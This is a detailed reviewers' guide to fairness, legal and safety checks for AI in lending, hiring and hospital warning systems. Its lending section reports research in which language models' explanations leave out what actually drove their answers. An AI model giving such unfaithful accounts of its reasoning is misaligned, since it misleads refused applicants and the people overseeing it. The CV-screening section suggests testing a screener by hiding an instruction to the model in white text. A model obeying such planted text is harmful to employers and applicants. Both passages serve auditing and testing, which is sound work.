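A lender that finds no less discriminatory model may not have searched hard enough. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method to check this for linear classifiers. It searches for the classifier with the smallest disparity that stays within fixed limits on errors, and either returns a better model or certifies that none exists. On consumer-finance datasets, they found that ordinary development can produce models with unnecessary disparities. The certificate covers only linear models built from the same data under the same limits, so it doesn't rule out a less discriminatory alternative for a lender that uses a more complex model or could obtain better data.

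Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), examine the limits of searches for less discriminatory alternatives. Anyone can fit a model perfectly to past cases once the results are known, so a definition based only on past data would include "alternatives" that fail on new applicants. They conclude that the law can't define an alternative by numbers alone and needs a standard of reasonableness. They also show that finding the best alternative can be computationally hard, but they consider this a weak obstacle in practice because a lender can improve on its current model without finding the best one.

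The hardest question is how much accuracy to give up to narrow gaps in approvals. After the dispute over education data, Upstart and two advocacy groups appointed the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax as monitor to examine Upstart's lending model. The monitor identified an alternative that would have reduced the gap in approvals for Black applicants, but Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy. The monitor favoured treating models as comparable if the difference in performance was within the statistical uncertainty of the measurement. Upstart did not accept this, and the final report, in March 2024, recorded an impasse.

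If a lender rejects an alternative model over any measured loss, random error can lead it to reject a model that is just as good. But if the tolerance depends on how uncertain the measurement is, a lender that tests on fewer loans has to accept larger losses. A lender can avoid both problems by setting the tolerance in advance as an amount of money and testing on enough loans to detect a loss of that size.

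### Whether American law still requires the search

Until this year, Regulation B, the CFPB's regulation under the 1974 Act, recognised disparate impact. Even a practice that met a legitimate business need could be unlawful if less harmful means would have met that need equally well. The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for this "effects test". Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies intended to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

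Two lawsuits seek to overturn the revision. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on 27 May. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, announced that suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

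Much of the dispute concerns the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), that phrase covers effects, because the Supreme Court used it in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case. The CFPB replies that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*. It also points out that the employment, age-discrimination and housing laws contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", but the Act does not.

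A 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing makes the CFPB's position harder to defend. The court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section on property loans that also has no such phrase. The CFPB argues that this section differs because it exempts appraisers, and the exemption would be pointless without disparate-impact liability. It argues that the exemptions in the credit law only permit what would otherwise be intentional discrimination.

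Congress's intentions are also in dispute. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives this history little weight because it puts the Act's text first and considers a later Congress's inaction weak evidence. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act allows disparate-impact liability and two have assumed it without deciding, none with much analysis of the text.

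The two sides also disagree about how the liability affects lenders. The CFPB, like the Office of Legal Counsel, fears that it pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. The CFPB also fears that it discourages new models that could expand credit. The plaintiffs answer that automated models can "bake in" past discrimination without anyone intending it, and that the CFPB relied on speculation about costs and benefits. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and say they have already lost work. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but their lost work is also evidence that some lenders are cutting back on testing.

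The plaintiffs have the better argument about consequences, since a model's builders may not notice or intend the harm it causes. It is much less certain that the courts will accept the plaintiffs' reading of the text.

Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, now tells its examiners to look only for evidence of disparate treatment when they check for credit discrimination, according to the bankers' association OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then voted 2–0 to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims and agreed to modify obligations from three earlier cases. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the decision to 7 August 2026. The FTC will continue to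 bring cases of disparate treatment in credit.

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticises estimating race from surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. That is a good reason to report the errors, but a lender that stopped the tests would know even less.

Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and home-improvement loans. Borrowers may be able to use state law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Place (2026) reported in September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step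 up its own enforcement. The Earnest settlement shows that a state can act on its own.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' demographics to test their policies. The CFPB declined to add this to the regulation, saying the guidance would need too much detail. A lender that continues to search for models with smaller racial gaps should therefore take legal advice on how it uses demographic data. The safest design uses the data to compare finished models, keeps it out of the models themselves, and applies one model and one cut-off to everyone. Even then, an opponent could argue that choosing one model over another to narrow a racial gap is itself a decision based on race. The lender will be in a stronger position if it can show that the chosen model meets its business needs as well as the rejected one does.

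### Reasons that a refused applicant can use

The revision did not change the rules on refusal notices, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* overview still lists among the topics Regulation B covers. A lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or explain how to request them.

Telling an applicant "You did not achieve a qualifying score" does not explain a credit denial, and Regulation B treats it as insufficient. A useful reason would be "Your card balances were 92% of your limits, and you made two payments more than 30 days late in the past year." The applicant can check both facts, correct an error and see what to change. Regulation B does not require this much detail, but ethics reviewers can ask for it.

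The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient income" is probably not an adequate reason. Circulars are easier to withdraw than regulations, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so reviewers should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular.

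Finding the principal reasons is harder than it sounds. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two methods for a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The two methods can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
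|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| Card balances | 20 | 40 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 12 |

The first method ranks card balances highest, while the second ranks payment history highest. Both rankings are valid because the methods are designed for different questions. The first is more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, since it shows what separated them from people who passed.

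Machine-learning models make the problem worse because their inputs interact. Suppose a model rejects applicants only if they have both high card balances and a short credit history. A method that divides responsibility between the inputs would assign half to each, while a method based on the easiest change would identify only the balances. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. A lender should choose its method before launch and then test the explanations it produces. If a refusal letter lists card balances as the reason, lowering them in the applicant's file should noticeably improve the score.

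### Tests of language models as lenders

A bank might also ask a general-purpose language model to read an application and recommend a decision. SR 26-2 does not cover such models, and the few published tests are already old.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave language models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. How they converted the records from tables into text affected both the accuracy and the fairness of the decisions. Adding a few worked examples improved performance but had mixed effects on fairness. Testing one prompt therefore gives little information about another, even with the same model.

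In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications, varying only the stated race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Instructing the models to use no bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. That instruction may work less well in practice, where files are more likely to suggest race through a name or address than to state it.

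In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, including loans. Without any correction, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disadvantage older people.

All these models are now several generations out of date, so neither the 120-point gap nor the simple remedy can be assumed to apply to a current one. A lender should test the exact model, prompt and file format it plans to use. One way is to create pairs of applications that are identical except for a name associated with one group or the other, and count the pairs that get different decisions. If *b* pairs favour the first group and *c* favour the second, then

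*z* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose the decisions differ in 40 of 1,000 pairs, with 30 favouring the first group and 10 the second. Then *z* is (30 − 10) ÷ √40, or about 3.2, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender should run each application several times, because the same model can give different results for the same application, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

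Language models also write convincing refusal letters, but these may not give the real reasons for the refusal. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues changed models' answers by adding misleading features to the prompts, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned those features. A lender should not let a language model refuse anyone until the lender can show that the stated reasons determined the decision.

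### Questions for the checklist

1. Why does the model need each input, and what happens to its accuracy and the approval gap without it?
2. Who validated the model, were they independent of its builders, and could they get it changed?
3. Did the validation cover automatic refusal rules, vendor models and any generative AI?
4. How many alternative models did the team try, what loss of performance had it agreed to accept, and did fresh data confirm the result?
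5. If the lender rejected a less discriminatory alternative, what would that alternative have cost in money, and who decided that the cost was too high?
6. Which federal and state laws apply to this type of loan, and when did a lawyer last check them?
7. How does the lender work out the principal reasons for a refusal, and does changing the stated factors change the score?
8. Could a refused applicant use the letter to find an error or improve a later application?
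9. If a language model has any part in the decision, did the lender test the current version with paired applications?

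## Reviewing hiring systems

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an employer has no equally clear record of who did a job well. Reviewers of a hiring system therefore have to examine closely how its scores relate to the work, and to do that they need to know how the software produces them.

### Five stages of a CV screener

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical hiring system into parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and the final choice.

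Parsing software extracts jobs, dates and skills from CVs with different layouts. If it misreads a two-column layout, it can record ten years of experience as a gap. Reviewers can test this stage by having a person extract the same facts from 50 CVs and comparing the results with the software's, and by submitting one CV as a Word file, a PDF and a scan. They should also ask what happens when parsing fails. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a tool from the software company Workday that grades an applicant's match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", but can also return "unable to score", and a recruiter in a hurry may never open applications with that result.

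Representation turns the text into a list of numbers that the software can compare. A common comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Suppose the software counts the words "payroll", "invoices" and "wages". The advert contains the first two, so its list is (1, 1, 0). An applicant who wrote about wages and invoices gets (0, 1, 1) and a similarity of 1 ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5, while an applicant who happened to choose the advert's words gets 1. Newer systems use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. "Wages" and "payroll" have similar embeddings, which fixes this error, but it is hard to tell what each number represents, and some may reflect an applicant's sex or background.

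The scoring stage ranks applicants by similarity or by a language model's rating. Reviewers should edit CVs in ways that ought to change the score, such as deleting a required qualification, and in ways that ought not to, such as changing the font. They should also try copying the advert into a weak CV and hiding an instruction to the model in white text.

The employer sets a cut-off to make a shortlist. If five of the top 20 names change when the system ranks the same 400 CVs again, the shortlist depends partly on chance. The recruiter then makes the final choice and may rely heavily on the ranking.

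A single prompt to a large language model can replace the first three stages. Punzi and colleagues warn that this makes it much harder to show that a system complies with the law. A reviewer sees only the CV and the score, and can't tell whether a misread date caused a bad score.

### Showing that a score relates to the job

If a selection practice disadvantages a protected group, American employment law requires the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An ethics review should ask for the same evidence even if there is no gap between groups.

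An employer can support a hiring test by showing that it samples the work, as when applicants for a payroll job correct a faulty payslip. That argument also suits a check for a required licence, but not a general score for "fit". For such a score, the employer needs to show that people who score higher go on to perform better. The usual measure is a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. If *r* is 0.3, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60% of people in the top half of the scores will be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% of people picked at random.

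Employers usually have performance records only for people they hired, and those records can understate how well a score predicts performance. Suppose 400 applicants fall into four groups of 100, by score (high or low) and interview (good or poor). In the group with a high score and a good interview, 80 would do the job well, compared with 50 in each group with only one of these and 20 in the group with neither. Among all applicants, 65% of high scorers and 35% of low scorers would do well, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the employer hires everyone except those with a low score and a poor interview, the only low scorers it hires are those who interviewed well. Of these, 50% succeed, so the gap in the employer's records is only 15 points.

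Here the records make a useful score look weaker than it is. Psychologists sometimes correct for this with

*r*(applicants) = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

where *U* is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. With *r* = 0.2 and *U* = 2, the corrected figure is 0.38. The formula assumes that the employer selected people on the score alone and that the relationship is a straight line. A vendor can nearly double its reported validity this way, so reviewers should ask for the uncorrected figure too. They should also ask how many people it rests on. With 100 hires, an *r* of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.38.

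A better design is to score applicants, hide the scores from recruiters, hire as before, and compare the scores with the hires' performance a year later. The employer still won't know how rejected applicants would have done, but the scores won't have influenced the hiring or the supervisors' ratings.

Inferred personality and emotion rarely pass this kind of check. The software must infer a trait from a face, voice or CV, and the trait must predict performance. If the inference correlates with the real trait at 0.3, the trait correlates with performance at 0.2, and the software captures nothing else of use, the score correlates with performance at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The inference is also often unstable. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) found that one product frequently gave the same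 CV different personality scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or as plain text.

Since February 2025 the EU has banned the use of AI in the workplace to infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The ban does not cover personality scores drawn from written answers, so a reviewer still has to ask for evidence that those scores predict anything.

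### Applicants with disabilities

A screening tool can disadvantage disabled applicants even if it has no record of which applicants are disabled. In a lawsuit against Workday, one plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies for illness, including "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court allowed the claim to proceed but has not decided whether the software does this. A reviewer can test for it by adding an 18-month employment gap to otherwise unchanged CVs and measuring how far they fall in the ranking.

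CVs can also reveal a disability through an achievement. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare a CV with versions that added disability-related items, such as an award and a scholarship. The additions should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked the CV with them first in only 15 of 60 trials. This rose to 37 when the researchers told it to avoid bias against disabled people. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one.

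Group averages are a poor guide to whether an assessment is fair to disabled applicants, because disabilities differ so much. If 20 of 1,000 disabled applicants use screen-reading software and none of them can finish an online test, the group's completion rate can still be 98%. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers criteria that screen out a single disabled person as well as those that screen out a group. The employer should try each assessment with people who have different impairments, tell applicants beforehand what it measures, and offer an alternative that takes no longer. A reviewer should ask why an assessment includes a timed reaction game, since someone who cannot play it may still be able to run a payroll.

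### Paired tests and what they have found

A paired test of a CV screener, like one for loan applications, uses two CVs that differ only in a name or another signal. Researchers first used the method on human recruiters. In one field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

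*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an influential early test of language models, examined only the representation stage. It put different names on more than 500 CVs and used three embedding models to match them with about 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of statistical tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages do not measure how often applicants would be hired. The embedding models are now well out of date.

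Later work showed how much bias depends on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias when prompts were simple. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. A vendor that tests a simple prompt but sells a detailed one may therefore miss bias in its product.

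In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test. They built pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education and work history for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies, and asked 14 language models whether each candidate should get a phone interview, "yes" or "no". Each model was tested on 24,024 pairs with one white-named and one Black-named candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as the human gap in the field experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results were not significant after correction for repeated tests.

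| Model | White minus Black callback rate | Male minus female callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their study included only one model from the older generation. They also used one short prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. They point out that a screener that favours Black or female applicants treats people unequally, just as one that favours white men does.

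Other recent tests found little or no average effect. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Switching the model between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them together had effects comparable to those of the names. An employer should therefore test the model in whichever of these modes it will use.

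A review can vary who wrote the CV as well as the name on it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer CVs they wrote. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. An ethics review should count this preference as a fault because it has nothing to do with the job, even though no law protects people who write their own CVs.

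### What a paired test cannot detect

A paired test varies only the applicant's demographic identity, so it misses any disadvantage that comes through the rest of the CV. If a screener marks down career breaks, for example, both CVs in a pair contain the same break and lose the same marks. The test then shows no gap, even though more women than men may have taken breaks. Removing names does not solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised CVs, and other work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

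Real applications can show gaps where paired tests find none. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one vendor's platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended every racial group at the same rate. This estimate measures the gap but doesn't identify its cause. Reviewers need real outcomes to find a gap and paired tests to check one possible explanation.

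An average can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose changing only the name alters the decision in 100 of 1,000 pairs, 50 in each direction. The average gap is zero, so the tool passes, even though the name decided the result in one pair in ten. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the most extreme praise and criticism varied with the name. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions unstable in both directions, which ordinary fairness tests might miss. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Reviewers should report the share of pairs with different answers alongside the gap, and compare it with the share among pairs in which both names suggest the same race and sex. If the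 two shares are equal, the model is reacting to names in general, which is still a good reason not to use it.

Testing one employer also does not show what happens when many employers buy the same screener. If ten employers each reject half of applicants for unrelated reasons, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them, compared with half if the employers use the same score and cut-off.

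### The HR-RAI toolkit

The most detailed checklist for hiring software is HR-RAI, which Punzi and colleagues developed with compliance and software staff at a bank. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, and the annex on technical documentation, into 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions. The articles cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Developers answer the questions with evidence and must satisfy every requirement.

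One question is which features of a candidate the team assumes will predict job performance. For the payroll screener, the team might list payroll experience and a bookkeeping certificate, with a reason for each. The toolkit suggests supporting the answer with the prompt, expert opinion and an ablation test, which removes a feature to see what changes. The team could delete university names from all 400 CVs and run the ranking again. If eight of the top 20 change, compared with one when the ranking is rerun with nothing deleted, university names affect the score even though the team didn't list them. The team must then show that university names predict performance or remove them from the input.

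Another question is whether the team has identified events in other companies' systems that could cause errors in its own. The obvious example is an update to the language model. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found a race gap of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and almost none in 2026, so a bias test of one version is weak evidence about the next. In a good answer, the team would name the exact version in use, set aside 200 test CVs with known scores, and rerun them after every update. If the ranking moved by more than an agreed amount, recruiters would go back to reading CVs until someone had repeated the tests.

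These questions are useful because a vague answer is easy to spot. But 488 of them could overwhelm a small company, and many cover how a team chose a measure without indicating what result would be good enough. The toolkit also has no test results, so nobody yet knows whether teams that use it build better screeners. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies in real workplaces and the involvement of applicants and civil society groups to future work.

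### What a buyer cannot learn about a language model

Most companies that sell screeners build them on another company's language model. Under the AI Act, the model's provider must document how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can demand the full version. The screener's developer is entitled to a shorter version with high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The developer then gives the employer instructions for use. Yet the developer is legally responsible for showing that the screener complies, and the employer must be able to explain a decision to an applicant who asks.

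An employer will therefore struggle to learn which CVs or hiring advice the model saw in training, what its provider did to change its treatment of different groups, or why one applicant scored 71 and another 68. Asking the model to explain the scores does not settle why they differ, since its explanation may not match what produced them. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a standard documentation form, but Punzi and colleagues think most of the information gap remains. They recommend contracts that require the model's provider to share the information the developer needs. The Act provides for model terms for such contracts, but the AI Office has not yet published them.

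Vendors' own test results can be just as hard to get. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data to people suing it, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). An employer shouldn't rely on tests it cannot see, even though a vendor may have good reasons to take confidential legal advice. The contract should give the employer a test report written for customers, notice before any model update, and the right to run its own paired tests.

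### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Some rejections arrived outside business hours, and at least one came within an hour of his application. He sued Workday in 2023. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed because employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to Workday's tools.

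In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. She had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible and raised a common question. Workday had argued that its software does not recommend anyone, but Lin found that hard to reconcile with the company's own description of a tool that grades how well applicants match a job.

More than 15,000 people have since joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class status for claims about race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or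 silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is a good reason not to treat rejections as proof of discrimination, because most applications fail anyway. But it does not show that the software is free of bias. To measure the software's effect, someone would have to compare success rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off, including people who got jobs and had no reason to sue. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because, Workday says, the data contain no ages. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

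In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, two job applicants allege that the hiring-software company Eightfold compiles information about candidates and scores them from zero to five on their likely success. They argue that this makes its output a consumer report, like a credit report. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants would then be entitled to know about the report, see it and dispute errors. The plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination, which is hard for people who cannot see their scores. Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. However the courts rule, a reviewer can ask whether applicants may see and correct the information behind a score.

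### Federal retreat and the states' reply

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law in employment. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines followed in 2026.

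None of this repeals the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so private plaintiffs have a firmer textual basis than they do in credit. The disability law has its own provision on criteria that screen people out. The law on age is less settled, because some appeals courts have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin allowed applicants' claims against Workday, and in July 2026 she refused the company an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

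PYMNTS reports that California's regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law applies in full to automated hiring decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut followed on 1 October with a law that stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

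On 22 June 2026 Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when it screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere, because the company allegedly runs the screening from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's reply that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". If the ruling stands, a vendor in California could face claims under that state's law wherever its customers are, and an employer that drops its tests because of the federal position would take a considerable legal risk.

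### Questions for the checklist

1. What happens to a CV at each stage, and what do recruiters do with applications that the software can't read?
2. How many names on the shortlist change if the same CVs go through twice?
3. What evidence links the score to performance in this job, how many people does it cover, and does it include anyone with a low score?
4. Does the tool infer personality or emotion? If so, why should the employer use it at all?
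5. Which disabled people tried the assessment, and what alternative can an applicant request?
6. Did the paired tests use the real prompt, the current model and the same method of rating or ranking? How many decisions changed in either direction?
7. Which signals besides names did the team vary, such as career breaks, dialect and AI-written text?
8. What gaps appear among real applicants, and does the employer hold the age and other data needed to find them?
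9. What will the vendor not disclose, and which of those gaps can the employer fill with its own tests?
10. Who must hear about a model update before it reaches applicants, and who can switch the screener off?

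## Reviewing systems whose errors can injure people

Reviews of lending and hiring software mostly compare how a system treats different groups. That isn't enough when an error can kill someone. A hospital warning system that misses half of all critically ill men and half of all critically ill women has equal miss rates but is still dangerous. Safety reviewers therefore start from hazards, the conditions that can lead to injury or death, and examine what the organisation has done about each one.

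Reviewers also consider rare, severe events separately from averages. Suppose two systems each delay treatment by an average of one minute per patient. The first delays every patient by a minute, which harms almost nobody, while the second delays one patient in 1,000 by nearly 17 hours, which could easily be fatal.

A trial without injuries is weak evidence that injuries are rare. If a hospital uses a system on *n* patients and sees no serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 patients, that limit is three in 1,000, or up to 150 injuries a year at a hospital that treats 50,000 people annually. Reviewers therefore have to work out how an injury could happen, and they should approve the system only for stated places, people and conditions.

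### Hazard analysis for a hospital warning system

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it at four health systems. The system gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm.

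To analyse the hazards of such a system, nurses, doctors and engineers follow a patient's stay from arrival to discharge and list what could go wrong at each step. They record the causes, the worst likely injury, how often it might happen, the controls that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. Five entries might look like this:

| Hazard | Causes | Worst injury | Likelihood | Controls | Remaining risk |
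|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses an ill patient | High threshold, unusual symptoms | Death | 20% of cases in the hospital's own test | Nurses continue routine checks | Nurses take the lack of an alarm as reassurance |
| An ill patient has no usable score | Blood results are late | Death | 10–30% of sepsis cases in Wong and colleagues' study | The screen shows "no score", and a nurse checks the patient | Staff skip checks on a busy night |
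| Staff ignore a correct alarm | Too many false alarms | Death | Unknown before use | Fewer repeat alarms, and a named nurse for each one | A patient gets worse while repeats are off |
| A well patient gets unneeded drugs | Staff treat an alarm as a diagnosis | Severe allergic reaction | Low per alarm, but false alarms are common | A clinician examines the patient first | Hurried examinations |
| Scores stop for everyone | A software update or lost data feed | Several deaths | Rare | An automatic check for missing scores, then manual screening | The time before anyone notices |

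ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out much the same steps. It also ranks controls, with safer design first, then protective measures such as automatic checks, then warnings and training. By that ranking, training nurses not to ignore alarms is the weakest kind of control for the third hazard.

The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates a new hazard. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alarms for eight hours, which substantially reduced the number of alarms. But a patient whose condition worsened two hours into the silence would trigger no new alarm. One solution is to let a sharp rise in the score override the silence.

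Many organisations rate each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A rare death (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5). Reviewers should look at every hazard that could kill, whatever its score.

### Why the likelihoods are hard to estimate

The motor in a hospital pump wears out, so its manufacturer can run 1,000 pumps and count the failures. A software error instead recurs whenever the same conditions arise, so its likelihood depends on how often they occur. If a hospital buys thermometers that report Fahrenheit to a system that expects Celsius, an error that had never happened before can affect every patient.

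The people who use a system can also make harm more or less likely. In Allegheny County, a software fault once gave child-protection staff some wrong risk scores. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Testing the software alone would therefore have overestimated the harm, but it would underestimate the harm in a hospital where nurses have stopped responding to alarms.

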